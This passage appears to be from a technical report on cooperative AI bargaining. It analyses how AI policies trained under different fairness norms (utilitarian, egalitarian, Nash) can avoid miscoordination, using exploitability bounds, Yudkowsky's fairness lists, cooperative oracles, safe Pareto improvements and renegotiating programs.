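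If a utilitarian player 1 keeps to the bound, player 2 gains nothing by misstating its norm. It gets 1 whether it claims to follow the Nash welfare function or the egalitarian one. The claim does affect player 1, which gets 3 if player 2 claims the Nash function and 2 if it claims the egalitarian one.

### The equilibrium that the partner prefers

Whether a policy is in equilibrium depends on the partner's policy. Suppose player 1 starts at Bach but switches permanently to Stravinsky if player 2 does not choose Bach too. This policy is not in equilibrium with a partner who always chooses Bach, since that partner would gain by choosing Stravinsky until player 1 switches. It is very nearly in equilibrium with a partner who always chooses Stravinsky, because player 2 already gets its favourite outcome and player 1 could gain only by switching one round earlier, which is worth an average of 0.08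 per round at a discount factor of 0.96.

In the menu game, where the players recognise each other's norms before they play, the equilibrium is exact. The flexible policy has switched from the equilibrium its own norm selects to the one its partner prefers. The claim should therefore be that no policy can be in equilibrium with a loyal partner and also reach an efficient compromise with a partner who demands more than loyalty would give it. Switching equilibria may matter little to a principal who cares mainly about avoiding breakdown. A committed utilitarian has more reason to object, because the total payoff falls from 5 to 4.

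The March 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues is less strict about equilibrium than the later appendix. It says that accepting both norms seems reasonable because it is robust, even though it is exploitable, and calls for research into solution concepts suited to this setting. A footnote suggests Markov-Conley chains as one alternative to Nash equilibrium. These are, roughly, the sets of profiles in which play ends up if players keep switching to replies that are at least as good. Mutual flexibility in the menu game would still not count as a solution under this alternative, because play would move from there to one of the equilibria in which one player insists.

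### Partners who cannot change

An incentive to dissent matters only if somebody can respond to it. If player 2's principal has already released a policy that always chooses Stravinsky and will never retrain it, player 1 gets 2 by giving way and nothing by holding out. Giving way cannot influence player 2's choice, because the policy is fixed.

However, other partners can behave in the same way. Suppose that a share f of player 1's partners are fixed and always choose Stravinsky, while the principals behind the rest see player 1's policy and train the best reply to it. If player 1 always chooses Bach, it gets 4 from the partners who can change and 0 from the fixed ones, for an average of 4(1 − f). If it gives way to partners who hold out for Stravinsky, they all hold out, and it gets 2 from each. Giving way is then better only if more than half of the partners are fixed. If nobody could imitate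 the fixed partners, giving way would earn an average of 4(1 − f) + 2f, which is better than always choosing Bach for any f above 0.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this kind of imitation. Two players divide a surplus, and each has a small chance of being an obstinate type who demands a certain share and rejects anything less. A player who is not obstinate begins by choosing an obstinate type to imitate. If the two demands are incompatible, each player waits for the other to concede, and the longer a player holds out, the more likely that player seems to be obstinate. The player with the weaker reputation must concede immediately with some probability. After that, each player concedes at a steady rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding.

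Small differences in reputation can have large effects in this model. Suppose that both players demand 60 per cent and are equally patient, but player 1 has a 10 per cent chance of being obstinate and player 2 only a 1 per cent chance. Abreu and Gul's formulas imply that player 2 concedes immediately nine times in ten. As both chances approach zero, the delay disappears. If there are also many possible demands to imitate, the players' shares become inversely proportional to their rates of impatience, so the division depends on patience rather than fairness.

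*Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer, 2015) tested the model in the laboratory by introducing obstinate types into a bargaining game. Subjects imitated these types, broadly as the theory predicts. So even if a principal expects its policy to meet only a few stubborn partners, conceding to them may affect how the others behave.

Player 1 could try to concede only to policies released before its own, since their principals could not have seen what it would do. But principals who expected this would hurry to release first, which brings back Schelling's race to commit.

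### How much temptation is too much

A profile that isn't an equilibrium can give players a large or small incentive to deviate. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) measures a profile's exploitability by the largest gain any player could make by deviating, rather than the average gain across players. On this measure, the policy that tosses a coin with egalitarians has an exploitability of 0.5 when paired with a loyal partner, because player 1 can gain nothing by deviating and player 2 can gain 0.5. The policy that gives way completely has an exploitability of about 1.

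A little exploitability buys a little efficiency. Suppose that player 1's policy lets player 2's principal gain up to ε₂ per round by abandoning the utilitarian norm. Similarly, player 2's policy lets player 1's principal gain up to ε₁ by abandoning the egalitarian norm. In cross-play, the two policies can then reach (2 + ε₁, 1 + ε₂), as long as this is feasible. The share of rounds that they spend apart falls from a third to

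(2 − ε₁ − 2ε₂)/6.

If both gains are 0.1, for example, the players waste 28 per cent of the rounds instead of 33 per cent. To eliminate the waste they need ε₁ + 2ε₂ = 2. The coin toss satisfies this with gains of 1 and 0.5, as does complete surrender by player 1, with gains of 0 and 1. The waste falls steadily as the gains grow, so a small concession never removes most of it.

The cost of retraining a policy may deter dissent when the gain is small, but that cost is paid once, while the gain recurs every round. At a discount factor of 0.96, a gain of 0.5 per round is worth 12.5 in total, so a loyal principal would stay loyal only if retraining cost more than that. With more patient players the total is larger, so the same retraining cost deters dissent only for smaller gains per round.

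### Is equilibrium the right standard?

A designer might reasonably ask why its policy should be in equilibrium with a loyal partner it may never meet. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, separate two aims that researchers often confuse. One is to find learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other. The other is to design an agent that earns a high reward against a chosen class of opponents. For the second aim, reaching an equilibrium "is not a goal in and of itself". They give the example of rock-paper-scissors tournaments, where the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random. The winner of the 2005 championship in Toronto, which had 495 entrants, credited his success to working out what his opponents were thinking.

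Shoham and colleagues describe a standard of the second kind from their own research. An algorithm should do almost as well as possible against a target class of opponents, get at least its security level against everyone else, and perform well with copies of itself. Suppose the target class consists of partners who always choose Bach and partners who always choose Stravinsky. Player 1 should then aim for a payoff of nearly 4 with the Bach partners and nearly 2 with the Stravinsky partners. The policy that starts at Bach and moves to Stravinsky if necessary achieves both. Unlike an equilibrium with a loyal partner, this standard requires player 1 to give way to partners who always choose Stravinsky.

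But Shoham and colleagues also warn that "one cannot separate learning from teaching". They illustrate this with a repeated game in which one row is better for the row player whatever the column player does.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

If the row player always chooses Down, an attentive column player settles on Left, and the row player gets 2. If the row player persistently chooses Up, it can teach the column player to choose Right, and the row player then gets 3. In the running game, a policy that learns to join its partner at Stravinsky teaches the partner to wait there. Shoham and colleagues also think that equilibria are more instructive when the game is simple and the players repeat it many times, and the running game meets both conditions.

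Taking partners as given can lower payoffs even when everyone wants the same thing. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) revisit the lever game of Hu and colleagues in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. An agent trained to do well with a population of ordinary self-play agents picks at random among the nine 1-point levers, because its partners choose from those. Designers who consider how their partners' designers choose will pick the 0.9-point lever instead. Either choice is sensible given the partners the designer expects.

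Principals who choose norms for their agents also respond to one another. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a "preference selection game" in which people choose their AI agents' preferences before the agents bargain. Economists have long known that a principal often does better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than the principal is. The choice of temperaments is limited with human negotiators, but Hadfield and Koh warn that the freedom to choose an AI agent's preferences could lead to a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, surveys models of deliberate commitment and reports that some inefficiency may be unavoidable when commitments are costly and may fail.

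The right standard therefore depends on whether the other principals can still respond. If a policy will meet only existing policies that nobody will revise, its designer should train the best reply to them and ignore the equilibrium condition. The designer cannot ignore that condition if the policy will influence what others train next, because a concession that makes sense against current policies changes the policies it will meet later. Companies that keep releasing new systems are mostly in this second situation.

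Requiring the designers' choices to be in equilibrium does not settle which norm they will follow, however. In *Efficient Learning Equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) require the learning algorithms themselves to be in equilibrium, so a designer who deviates soon regrets it. They prove that such algorithms, with the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium as their target, exist when players can observe one another's actions and rewards perfectly. The running game has several Nash equilibria, so two designers could choose algorithms from different equilibrium pairs, each aimed at a different Nash equilibrium, and be back in cross-play.

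## Accepting an unfair deal only when the other side also loses

A concession encourages partners to dissent only if dissenters end up with more than loyal partners. A policy can therefore accept some deals that its designer considers unfair, as long as they also leave the partner worse off than the fair deal would. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this rule in a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, and commenters added a simpler version and several objections.

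### Fair shares in a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma

In Yudkowsky's example, two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma four times. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents can read each other's source code, so each can cooperate on condition that the other does, which works like a binding contract. If they fail to agree, they defect in every round and get (8, 8). If they cooperate in every round, they get (12, 12), which agent 1 considers fair.

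Suppose agent 2 wants to defect in one round while agent 1 cooperates in all four, for payoffs of (9, 14). Agent 1 would gain 1 by agreeing. Yudkowsky argues that it should refuse, because any agent that could read its code would otherwise offer it only this deal. He calls an agent exploitable if it accepts a deal that gives it less, and its partner more, than its fair outcome would. A utilitarian player 1 who gives way completely in the running game is exploitable in this sense, since it gets 2 instead of 4 while player 2 gets 2 instead of 1.

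But agent 2 may sincerely believe that (11, 13) is fair and that (12, 12) is too generous to agent 1. If agent 1 accepts (11, 13), other agents have a reason to adjust their ideas of fairness in their own favour. Accepting (10, 11) doesn't give them that reason, because agent 2 gets only 11 when it could have had 12 by agreeing to (12, 12). Agent 2 can likewise accept (10, 11), because agent 1 gets less than the 11 that agent 2 thinks fair. Both agents prefer this deal to (8, 8), though neither likes it.

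The numbers are only illustrative, because (11, 13) is not quite achievable. Each time agent 2 defects while agent 1 cooperates, agent 1 loses 3 and agent 2 gains 2, so agent 2 can get at most about 12.67 when agent 1 gets 11. The argument works equally well with 12.67.

An agent can prepare a list of acceptable deals in advance, starting with the fair one and continuing with deals that are each worse for both sides than the one before. Yudkowsky gives the example of (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). The agent may lose more at each step than its partner, as long as the partner loses something. If the deals become too lopsided, the agent stops and accepts the outcome without an agreement. The partner works down its own list, and the two lists should have a deal in common unless one side's idea of fairness is extreme.

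Yudkowsky takes the fair outcome as given, since two agents' payoffs have no common unit in which to divide them equally. His rule doesn't need one, because it compares only the same partner's payoffs from different deals. However, it must account for the partner's other opportunities. If a paperclip seller accepts an unfairly low price but sells the buyer only half as many paperclips, the buyer can get the other half from another seller making the same offer, and so end up with the full quantity at the low price.

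### Giving each side what the other thinks it deserves

A commenter addressed as Stuart proposed a simpler rule that gives each agent the payoff the other considers fair for it. Agent 2 thinks agent 1 deserves 11, and agent 1 thinks agent 2 deserves 12, so the result is (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). On a graph of the two payoffs, this point is the corner of the region where neither agent gets more than the other thinks it should.

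The deal does not quite satisfy Yudkowsky's rule, because agent 2 gets exactly its fair share of 12, not less. Agent 2 neither gains nor loses by disagreeing with agent 1 about fairness.

In the running game, a utilitarian player 1 considers (4, 1) fair and an egalitarian player 2 considers (2, 2) fair. Player 1 therefore gets 2 and player 2 gets 1, which is the bound that Stastny and colleagues derive for cross-play. The two results agree because both rule out any gain from dissent. If π^w is player 1's idea of a fair profile and π^w′ is player 2's, the corner is

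(V₁(π^w′), V₂(π^w)).

Insisting policies from equilibrium profiles cannot do better than this limit, and following Stuart's rule amounts to aiming for it. One way to reach it is the schedule in which players spend a third of the rounds apart.

In the conceding pairing, player 1 thinks (2, 2) is fair and player 2 thinks (4, 1) is fair, so the formula gives (4, 2), which they cannot reach. Neither objects to any efficient deal, since player 2 never gets more than 2 and player 1 never gets more than 4. They still have to choose one, but each would be satisfied with the deal the other prefers.

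### A partner with nothing to lose

At the corner, as at the bound, player 2 gets the same payoff whether it is loyal or dissents, but dissenting lowers a utilitarian player 1's payoff from 4 to 2.

One commenter on the post made this the main objection to Stuart's proposal. He imagined agents called "pirates", who choose what is best for themselves and break ties by picking whatever is worst for the other side. Such agents are as rational as any others in game theory, which usually leaves open what an indifferent player does. An agent with a slight taste for hurting others would behave the same way, and a little noise in communication could also decide the tie. Another commenter pointed out that a player could threaten to change its idea of fairness unless it got a better deal, again without losing anything. Stuart agreed but replied that every system is vulnerable to such threats.

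Yudkowsky's descending list solves the problem of indifference because the partner loses a little at every step. Suppose player 1 accepts a deal only if

V₂ ≤ 1 − (s/2)(4 − V₁),

and player 2 accepts one only if

V₁ ≤ 2 − 2s(2 − V₂).

The slope s measures how much each player makes the other lose relative to its own losses. The factors of ½ and 2 appear because player 1's payoffs vary over twice the range of player 2's. At s = 0, these conditions give the corner. At any higher slope, player 2 loses at least s/2 for each unit it makes player 1 lose. If player 2 would give up at most 0.01 to make player 1 lose 1, any slope above 0.02 deters it.

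The best deal that satisfies both conditions is

(2, 1) × (1 − 2s)/(1 − s).

At a slope of 0.02, honest dissenters get (1.96, 0.98), so a deterrent against mild spite costs them only about 2 per cent.

### How steep the slope should be

Steeper slopes give partners a stronger reason to accept a player's idea of fairness, but they also destroy more value when the partner sincerely disagrees. In the running game, two players who sincerely disagree get (1.78, 0.89) instead of (2, 1) at s = 0.1, and nothing at s = 0.5. A commenter who generalised the lists to curves noticed that each side also has a selfish reason to make its own slope gentler. If the partner's slope is positive, anything that lowers the partner's payoff makes the partner demand a further sacrifice. Two agents with fixed ideas of fairness would therefore both prefer slopes close to zero and end up almost at the corner.

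The commenter who described the pirates similarly expected the penalties to shrink towards zero between very capable agents who could read each other's decision procedures, but to remain useful where agents trusted each other less.

In the same thread, Yudkowsky gave a reason for steeper slopes. An agent may meet many partners, a few of whom will accept an exploitative deal. If the agent loses nothing by making exaggerated claims to the others, a single partner who accepts is enough to make exaggeration worthwhile. Every agent then has an incentive to exaggerate, and two agents who both do so lose a lot of value when they meet.

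The running game shows how strong the deterrent has to be. Suppose a share e of the policies in player 1's position give way at Stravinsky, while the rest use a slope of s. A player 2 who falsely claims to be egalitarian, and applies no slope itself, gets 2 instead of 1 from the policies that give way and 1 − s instead of 1 from the others. The false claim lowers player 2's expected payoff if (1 − e)s is greater than e, so the slope has to exceed the break-even value of e/(1 − e). The last column of the table shows what two honest dissenters get if both use the break-even slope.

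| Share of soft policies | Break-even slope | Payoffs of honest dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2, 1 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.75, 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.33, 0.67 |
| 33% | 0.50 | 0, 0 |

When 20 per cent of policies are soft, honest dissenters get no more than the players could guarantee themselves without any agreement. So a policy that gives way harms both itself and the other policies in its position, because they have to punish dissent more severely to compensate.

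### Fair sets that always overlap

Yudkowsky's lists leave open whether the two sides will find a deal they both accept. Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives a formal version in which such a deal always exists, for any number of players. The post is part of a series he developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon on agents that can reason about one another's behaviour.

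Each player i chooses a probability distribution over a finite set of actions. The set of these distributions is Δ_i, and R is the set of all combinations r = (r₁, …, r_n) of the players' choices. Player i's fair set F_i contains the combinations in which it does not feel exploited. A player may be happy to exploit others, so its fair set can include outcomes that those others would consider unfair.

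A fair set has to meet one condition. There must be a rule f_i that assigns to every combination r a set of choices for player i, such that

r is in F_i exactly when r_i is in f_i(r).

The assigned sets must be convex and nonempty, so player i always has some response with which it does not feel exploited, whatever the others do. The rule must also have a closed graph, which means that if the others' behaviour and player i's permitted responses to it both converge, the limiting response is permitted against the limiting behaviour. Garrabrant calls such rules Kakutani maps, after Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

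The proof that the fair sets overlap takes two steps.

1. Combine the players' rules into one that assigns the set f₁(r) × … × f_n(r) to each r. This is also a Kakutani map, so by the theorem some r belongs to its own assigned set. For that r, every r_i is in f_i(r), so r is in every fair set.
2. The set F of all such points is closed and bounded. Choose the points of F that are best for player 1, then among those the points that are best for player 2, and so on. Whatever remains is Pareto-optimal within F.

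The players then pick an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within F, which may be inefficient in the game as a whole.

Garrabrant's second example corresponds to Yudkowsky's descending lists. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with probabilities p and q, and their payoffs are U₁ = 2q − p and U₂ = 2p − q. Each thinks that it should cooperate 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates. That would give the player itself 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, the player wants the other to fall short of 0.8 by at least 0.1. Player 1's condition is therefore

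0.8 − U₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U₁).

Substituting the payoffs gives 2.1p ≤ 1.2q + 0.69, or p ≤ (40q + 23)/70. Player 2's condition is the same with p and q exchanged. Both players do best where both conditions are equalities, so 70p = 40p + 23 and p = q = 23/30. Each player gets about 0.77. The corner would give each 0.8, and full cooperation would give each 1, so in this game the disagreement lowers payoffs much more than the slope does.

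A breakdown is still possible when the players' fair sets overlap. In the running game, suppose player 1 objects to any outcome that gives player 2 more than 1, and player 2 objects to any that gives player 1 more than 2. Player 1 can always satisfy its condition by choosing Bach, and player 2 can satisfy its condition by choosing Stravinsky. The two fair sets therefore overlap, but the overlap includes the mismatch that pays (0, 0). The players avoid it only because they look for a Pareto-optimal point within the overlap.

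Even then, a single round of the running game is harder than Garrabrant's example. His players randomise independently, so if they match equally often at both concerts, they can match in at most half of the rounds. To reach (2, 1), they would have to match in two thirds of them, split equally between the concerts. The best outcomes that neither player objects to range from (1.33, 1) to (2, 0.67), and the players again disagree about which to choose. Garrabrant's procedure picks one arbitrarily. A shared coin or a schedule would make (2, 1) available and remove this second conflict.

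The procedure also does not protect a player who always cooperates and considers that fair. In Garrabrant's third example, such a player meets one who objects only to getting less than its partner. Every level of cooperation by the second player is then acceptable and Pareto-optimal within the overlap, so the procedure does not determine how much the second player cooperates. A later post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series adds a bystander who cannot act but whose payoff is −U₁ − U₂. This makes every outcome Pareto-optimal, because any improvement for the players hurts the bystander. Two players who insist on cooperating equally often may then end up with mutual defection, and the post refines the notion of Pareto-optimality to deal with this.

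### Refusing at random

Another of Yudkowsky's commenters suggested accepting unfair deals with a probability low enough that the partner gains nothing by asking for them. If the partner demands (11, 13) in the four-round game, the agent accepts with probability 0.8 and otherwise defects throughout. The partner's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair deal, and the agent's is 10.4.

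If the partner would get y from the fair deal, y′ from its own demand and d from no deal, the break-even probability is

(y − d)/(y′ − d).

In the running game, an egalitarian player 2 demands joint Stravinsky, which gives player 2 a payoff of 2 instead of the 1 that a utilitarian player 1 considers fair. The break-even probability is ½, so player 1 goes to Stravinsky in half of the rounds and to Bach in the rest, and both players average 1.

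| | Agent or player 1's fair deal | Partner's demand | Corner | Random refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-round Prisoner's Dilemma | 12, 12 | 11, 13 | 11, 12 | 10.4, 12 |
| Running game | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

In both games the partner gets the same from random refusal as at the corner, so refusal deters dissent equally well, but player 1 gets less. In the running game, player 1 gets only half as much as at the corner, which is less than the 1.33 it could guarantee itself by choosing Stravinsky in two rounds out of three. However, that policy would also give 1.33 to a partner who always chooses Stravinsky, which is more than a loyal partner gets.

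Random refusal works without the partner's cooperation, which is its advantage. Reaching (2, 1) requires player 2 to play Bach in some rounds. If player 2 always plays Stravinsky, the two players always get equal payoffs, and (1, 1) is the most that player 1 can get without rewarding dissent. A designer could use a schedule with partners who recognise it and random refusal with those who do not.

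If the agent accepts an unfair deal with the break-even probability, its partner expects the same payoff from demanding that deal as from offering the fair one. Someone in the thread called the agent exploitable because it does worse than under the fair deal while its partner does not. The reply was that the partner gains nothing by making the demand, and that the agent can also accept slightly less often, which leaves the partner with slightly less than the fair amount on average. For example, if two people consider an equal split of 100 euros fair and one demands 80, the other should accept with a probability just below 5/8, so that the proposer expects just under 50 euros. The proposer's expected payoff should fall further as the demand grows.

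The commenter guessed that two agents who both use random refusal would average about (11, 12) in the four-round game, but the result depends on how they make offers. If a coin flip decides whose idea of fairness they consider, agent 2 accepts (12, 12) with probability 0.75, for expected payoffs of (11, 11), and agent 1 accepts (11, 13) with probability 0.8, for expected payoffs of (10.4, 12). The average is (10.7, 11.5), which is worse for both agents than the corner.

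The same commenter proposed bringing in a third party to collect the value that the other two would otherwise waste. Nobody would then gain by dissenting, and no value would be lost overall. This assumes that the third party does not secretly return some of the value, which would reward dissent again. It also requires an outsider, so it fails for a deal that includes everyone.

### Bargaining onward from the corner

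Agents at the corner can usually see another deal that both would prefer. The ROSE value, a 2022 solution for games in which players can pay each other, starts from a corner and improves on it. In the two-player version, each player treats the outcome it could secure by moving first as fair and stops the other from getting more than that outcome would give them. The players then move to an efficient outcome and divide the gain equally. This method is meant to stop players from getting better deals simply by acquiring the power to harm one another.

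A similar second step in the running game would take the players from (2, 1) to the even mix at (3, 1.5), which gives each player half of its largest possible gain. But if players simply announced their ideas of fairness, this step would reward exaggeration. If player 2 is egalitarian, a player 1 who sincerely follows the Nash function would start from (2, 1.5) and end with 2.5. It could get 3 by claiming to be utilitarian.

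The ROSE value avoids this problem by deriving both starting claims from the game itself. This does not help principals already committed to other principles, because they would first have to agree to use the ROSE value. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying a form of renegotiation that does not require the parties to agree on what is fair. The aim is to find changes to their bargaining strategies that make everyone better off, whatever strategies they started with.

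## Renegotiation and rules for settling the disagreement

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever they would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) illustrates the idea with two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament appoints a commission, which decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so both commissions will raise one. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

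The parliaments cannot predict whether their commissions will avoid a war, and may not even be able to estimate the probability. They can still improve matters by jointly instructing the commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of demands like a war. The commissions then face the same choice and incentives as before, so one that would have backed down still will. But if neither backs down, the clash does no damage. Each instruction must depend on the other parliament giving the same one, because otherwise a country could gain by sending an army against an unarmed neighbour.

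If Π(Γ) is the outcome that the representatives reach in a game Γ, a modified game Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement when

u_i(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u_i(Π(Γ)) for every player i, with certainty,

where u_i is the payoff to the original player, not the artificial payoff in the instructions. The argument assumes that representatives never choose an action that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. It also assumes that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs. Neither assumption says which equilibrium they will choose.

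### Why the running game resists this

Artificial goals help only if the other side can check that a representative pursues them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses commitments that an observer can check afterwards from the players' actions. In its example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can claim the disputed part by announcement or with its navy. They write their choices on paper instead of acting directly, reveal them together, and carry out the lottery they agreed on beforehand for that combination of choices. The table gives the payoffs of acting directly, followed by those of the lotteries.

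| | Country 2 announces | Country 2 sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 announces | 2, 2 → 3.2, 3.2 | 0, 5 → 2, 5 |
| Country 1 sends its navy | 5, 0 → 5, 2 | −10, −10 → −4, −4 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, which leaves the incentives unchanged and lowers no payoff. The lotteries can pay more because they use actions that neither country would choose by default, such as claiming the whole seaway. If one country claims it with its navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1 respectively. A lottery that gives country 1 the naval role with probability 2/3 and country 2 that role otherwise therefore pays them 5 and 2 on average.

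This method fails in the running game. Player i's new payoff must be m_i v_i + b_i, with m_i above 0. The outcomes (4, 1) and (2, 2) are Pareto-optimal, so both must stay as they are. For player 1, 4m₁ + b₁ = 4 and 2m₁ + b₁ = 2, so m₁ = 1 and b₁ = 0. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so a mismatch still gives (0, 0). In the extended version of their paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that no such improvement exists in any two-player game where the possible outcomes include two different Pareto-optimal pairs of payoffs. Bargaining problems commonly have this feature.

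Side payments make an improvement possible. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows this for an asymmetric game of Chicken. Applying its method to the running game gives the following payoffs.

| | Player 2 writes B | Player 2 writes S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 writes B | 4, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Player 1 writes S | 2, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both write S, for instance, they go to Bach together and player 1 pays player 2 one unit. But player 1 gets the whole improvement. Player 2's payoff from joint Bach has to stay at 1, and rescaling its payoffs around 1 would lower either its 0 or its 2.

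Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a scheme that can spread the gains more widely by selling part of the payoff to an outsider. The players always go to Bach, which produces a total of 5, and use payments to give each player what the original game would have paid for the choices they wrote down. The outsider buys the right to whatever is left over, which is 5 after a mismatch, 1 if both wrote S, and nothing if both wrote B. A buyer who expects them to play the game's third equilibrium, with average payoffs of (1.33, 0.67), should pay up to 3. If the players split this equally, they get about (2.83, 2.17). They must not make other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by promising to miscoordinate. Both schemes also require a unit of payoff that players can transfer to each other. The players may disagree about welfare partly because they have no such unit.

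### Programs that read each other

Another approach is to let the players' programs look for an improvement after their demands turn out to conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies games in which each principal submits a computer program that can read the other's code before it acts. In the paper's Scheduling Game, two assistants have to agree on one of three time slots for a meeting. Meeting in slot 1 gives payoffs of (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3) and slot 3 gives (1, 1). If they choose different slots, they don't meet and both get 0.

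Programs that can read each other's code may still fail to agree on a slot. Suppose each principal expects the other to submit a program that demands its own preferred slot but gives in to any program that unconditionally demands the other slot. Each principal's best reply is then to submit a program that makes an unconditional demand. As a result, one program always chooses slot 1, the other always chooses slot 2, and they never meet.

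This outcome is a subjective equilibrium. Each player i has beliefs β_i about the program p_j that the other will submit, and chooses a program p_i* that maximises its expected payoff given those beliefs:

p_i* ∈ arg max over p_i of E_{p_j ∼ β_i} [ U_i(p_i, p_j) ].

In a subjective equilibrium, each player's program is a best reply to what that player believes about the other's program, and those beliefs can be wrong. A Nash equilibrium requires a best reply to the program the other player actually uses. Subjective equilibrium therefore suits principals who train their policies separately, since each may reasonably expect the other to give way.

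A renegotiation program adds a second stage to an ordinary program, which serves as its default.

1. It checks whether the partner's program can renegotiate too. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
3. Each program proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both players as the default outcome.
4. If the proposals match, both programs carry them out. Otherwise they play their defaults.

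In the Scheduling Game, both programs might propose slot 3 whenever their demands clash. This would turn (0, 0) into (1, 1) and leave the outcomes of successful demands unchanged, so it is a safe Pareto improvement for any pair of defaults. It requires neither artificial goals nor a fixed change of scale, because the programs can change the bad outcomes without affecting the good ones.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld similarly find that if players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, a safe improvement exists whenever at least one possible outcome is inefficient. In the running game, the players could replace a mismatch with any efficient deal. But player 1 would prefer joint Bach and player 2 joint Stravinsky, so they have to bargain over which improvement to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

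### Sets of acceptable outcomes

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the selection problem by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. Otherwise, the programs play their defaults.

The players have to use the same rule for picking from the overlap, but they have little reason to fight over which one. They can reproduce any result of one rule under another by adjusting their sets, so a player can accept the other's preferred rule without conceding on the outcome.

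A program must also be able to vary its set for different partners. Suppose that player 1 in the Scheduling Game would otherwise reach a deal with payoffs of (1.5, 0.5) with a certain partner. If player 1 adds slot 3 to its set for every partner, and this partner also accepts slot 3, the rule might pick (1, 1) instead, and player 1 would lose 0.5. Player 1 avoids this by adding slot 3 only for partners with whom it would otherwise get less than 1.

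### The payoffs that renegotiation secures

The Pareto meet minimum consists of each player's worst payoff among all Pareto-optimal outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues take the idea from the economist Matthew Rabin's work on communication before a game. In the Scheduling Game, the Pareto-optimal outcomes range from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1). In the running game, they range from (4, 1) to (2, 2), so the Pareto meet minimum is (2, 1).

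Rabin showed that players in a bargaining problem get at least these payoffs if each knows the other's strategy, apart from any randomisation, but may get less if they only have reasonable, possibly mistaken beliefs. DiGiovanni and colleagues restore the guarantee in the second case by using programs that renegotiate.

Their construction takes any program and adds certain outcomes to its set. If the players would otherwise reach an outcome a, player i adds every outcome x with

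u_i(x) ≥ max{m_i, u_i(a)} and u_j(x) = max{m_j, u_j(a)},

where (m₁, m₂) is the Pareto meet minimum. Player i thus offers to raise the partner to its minimum but no further, and accepts anything from its own minimum upwards. After a mismatch in the running game, player 1 adds all feasible deals that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 2. Player 2 adds all those that give player 1 exactly 2 and player 2 at least 1. The two additions have only (2, 1) in common, so the players don't have to guess which improvement the other has in mind.

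According to the theorem, players weakly prefer the extended programs. More precisely, suppose some player gets less than its minimum in a subjective equilibrium. If both players extend their programs and keep the same beliefs, the result is another subjective equilibrium in which both get at least their minimum. The proof compares the old and new programs against each partner that a player thinks possible.

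1. If the partner accepts none of the added outcomes, the result is the same as before.
2. If the partner does accept some of them, they are all at least as good for both players as the old result. The rule for picking from the overlap must respect such improvements, so the new result is no worse for either player.
3. The extension therefore never lowers a player's expected payoff, and a program that was a best reply to the player's beliefs remains one after the extension.
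4. When both programs have the extension, their sets overlap at a point that gives both players at least the Pareto meet minimum.

The comparison depends on the assumption that partners do not punish renegotiation. If two programs fail to renegotiate, each must treat the other as it would treat the other's default program. If a player adds only the outcomes described above, the partner may respond by adding outcomes of the same kind but not by withdrawing any. DiGiovanni and colleagues think this is reasonable because the additions give the partner nothing to gain by becoming tougher. The theorem shows only that the extension does no harm. To conclude that players will use it, one must also assume that they prefer more opportunities for agreement when their expected payoffs are equal.

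### How the floor compares with the upper bound

When the two norms select opposite ends of the efficient range, as the utilitarian and egalitarian functions do in the running game, the Pareto meet minimum equals the upper bound on cross-play payoffs, which is (2, 1) in this game. Programs that renegotiate in this way get at least these payoffs, which are the most that insisting policies from equilibrium profiles can get against each other.

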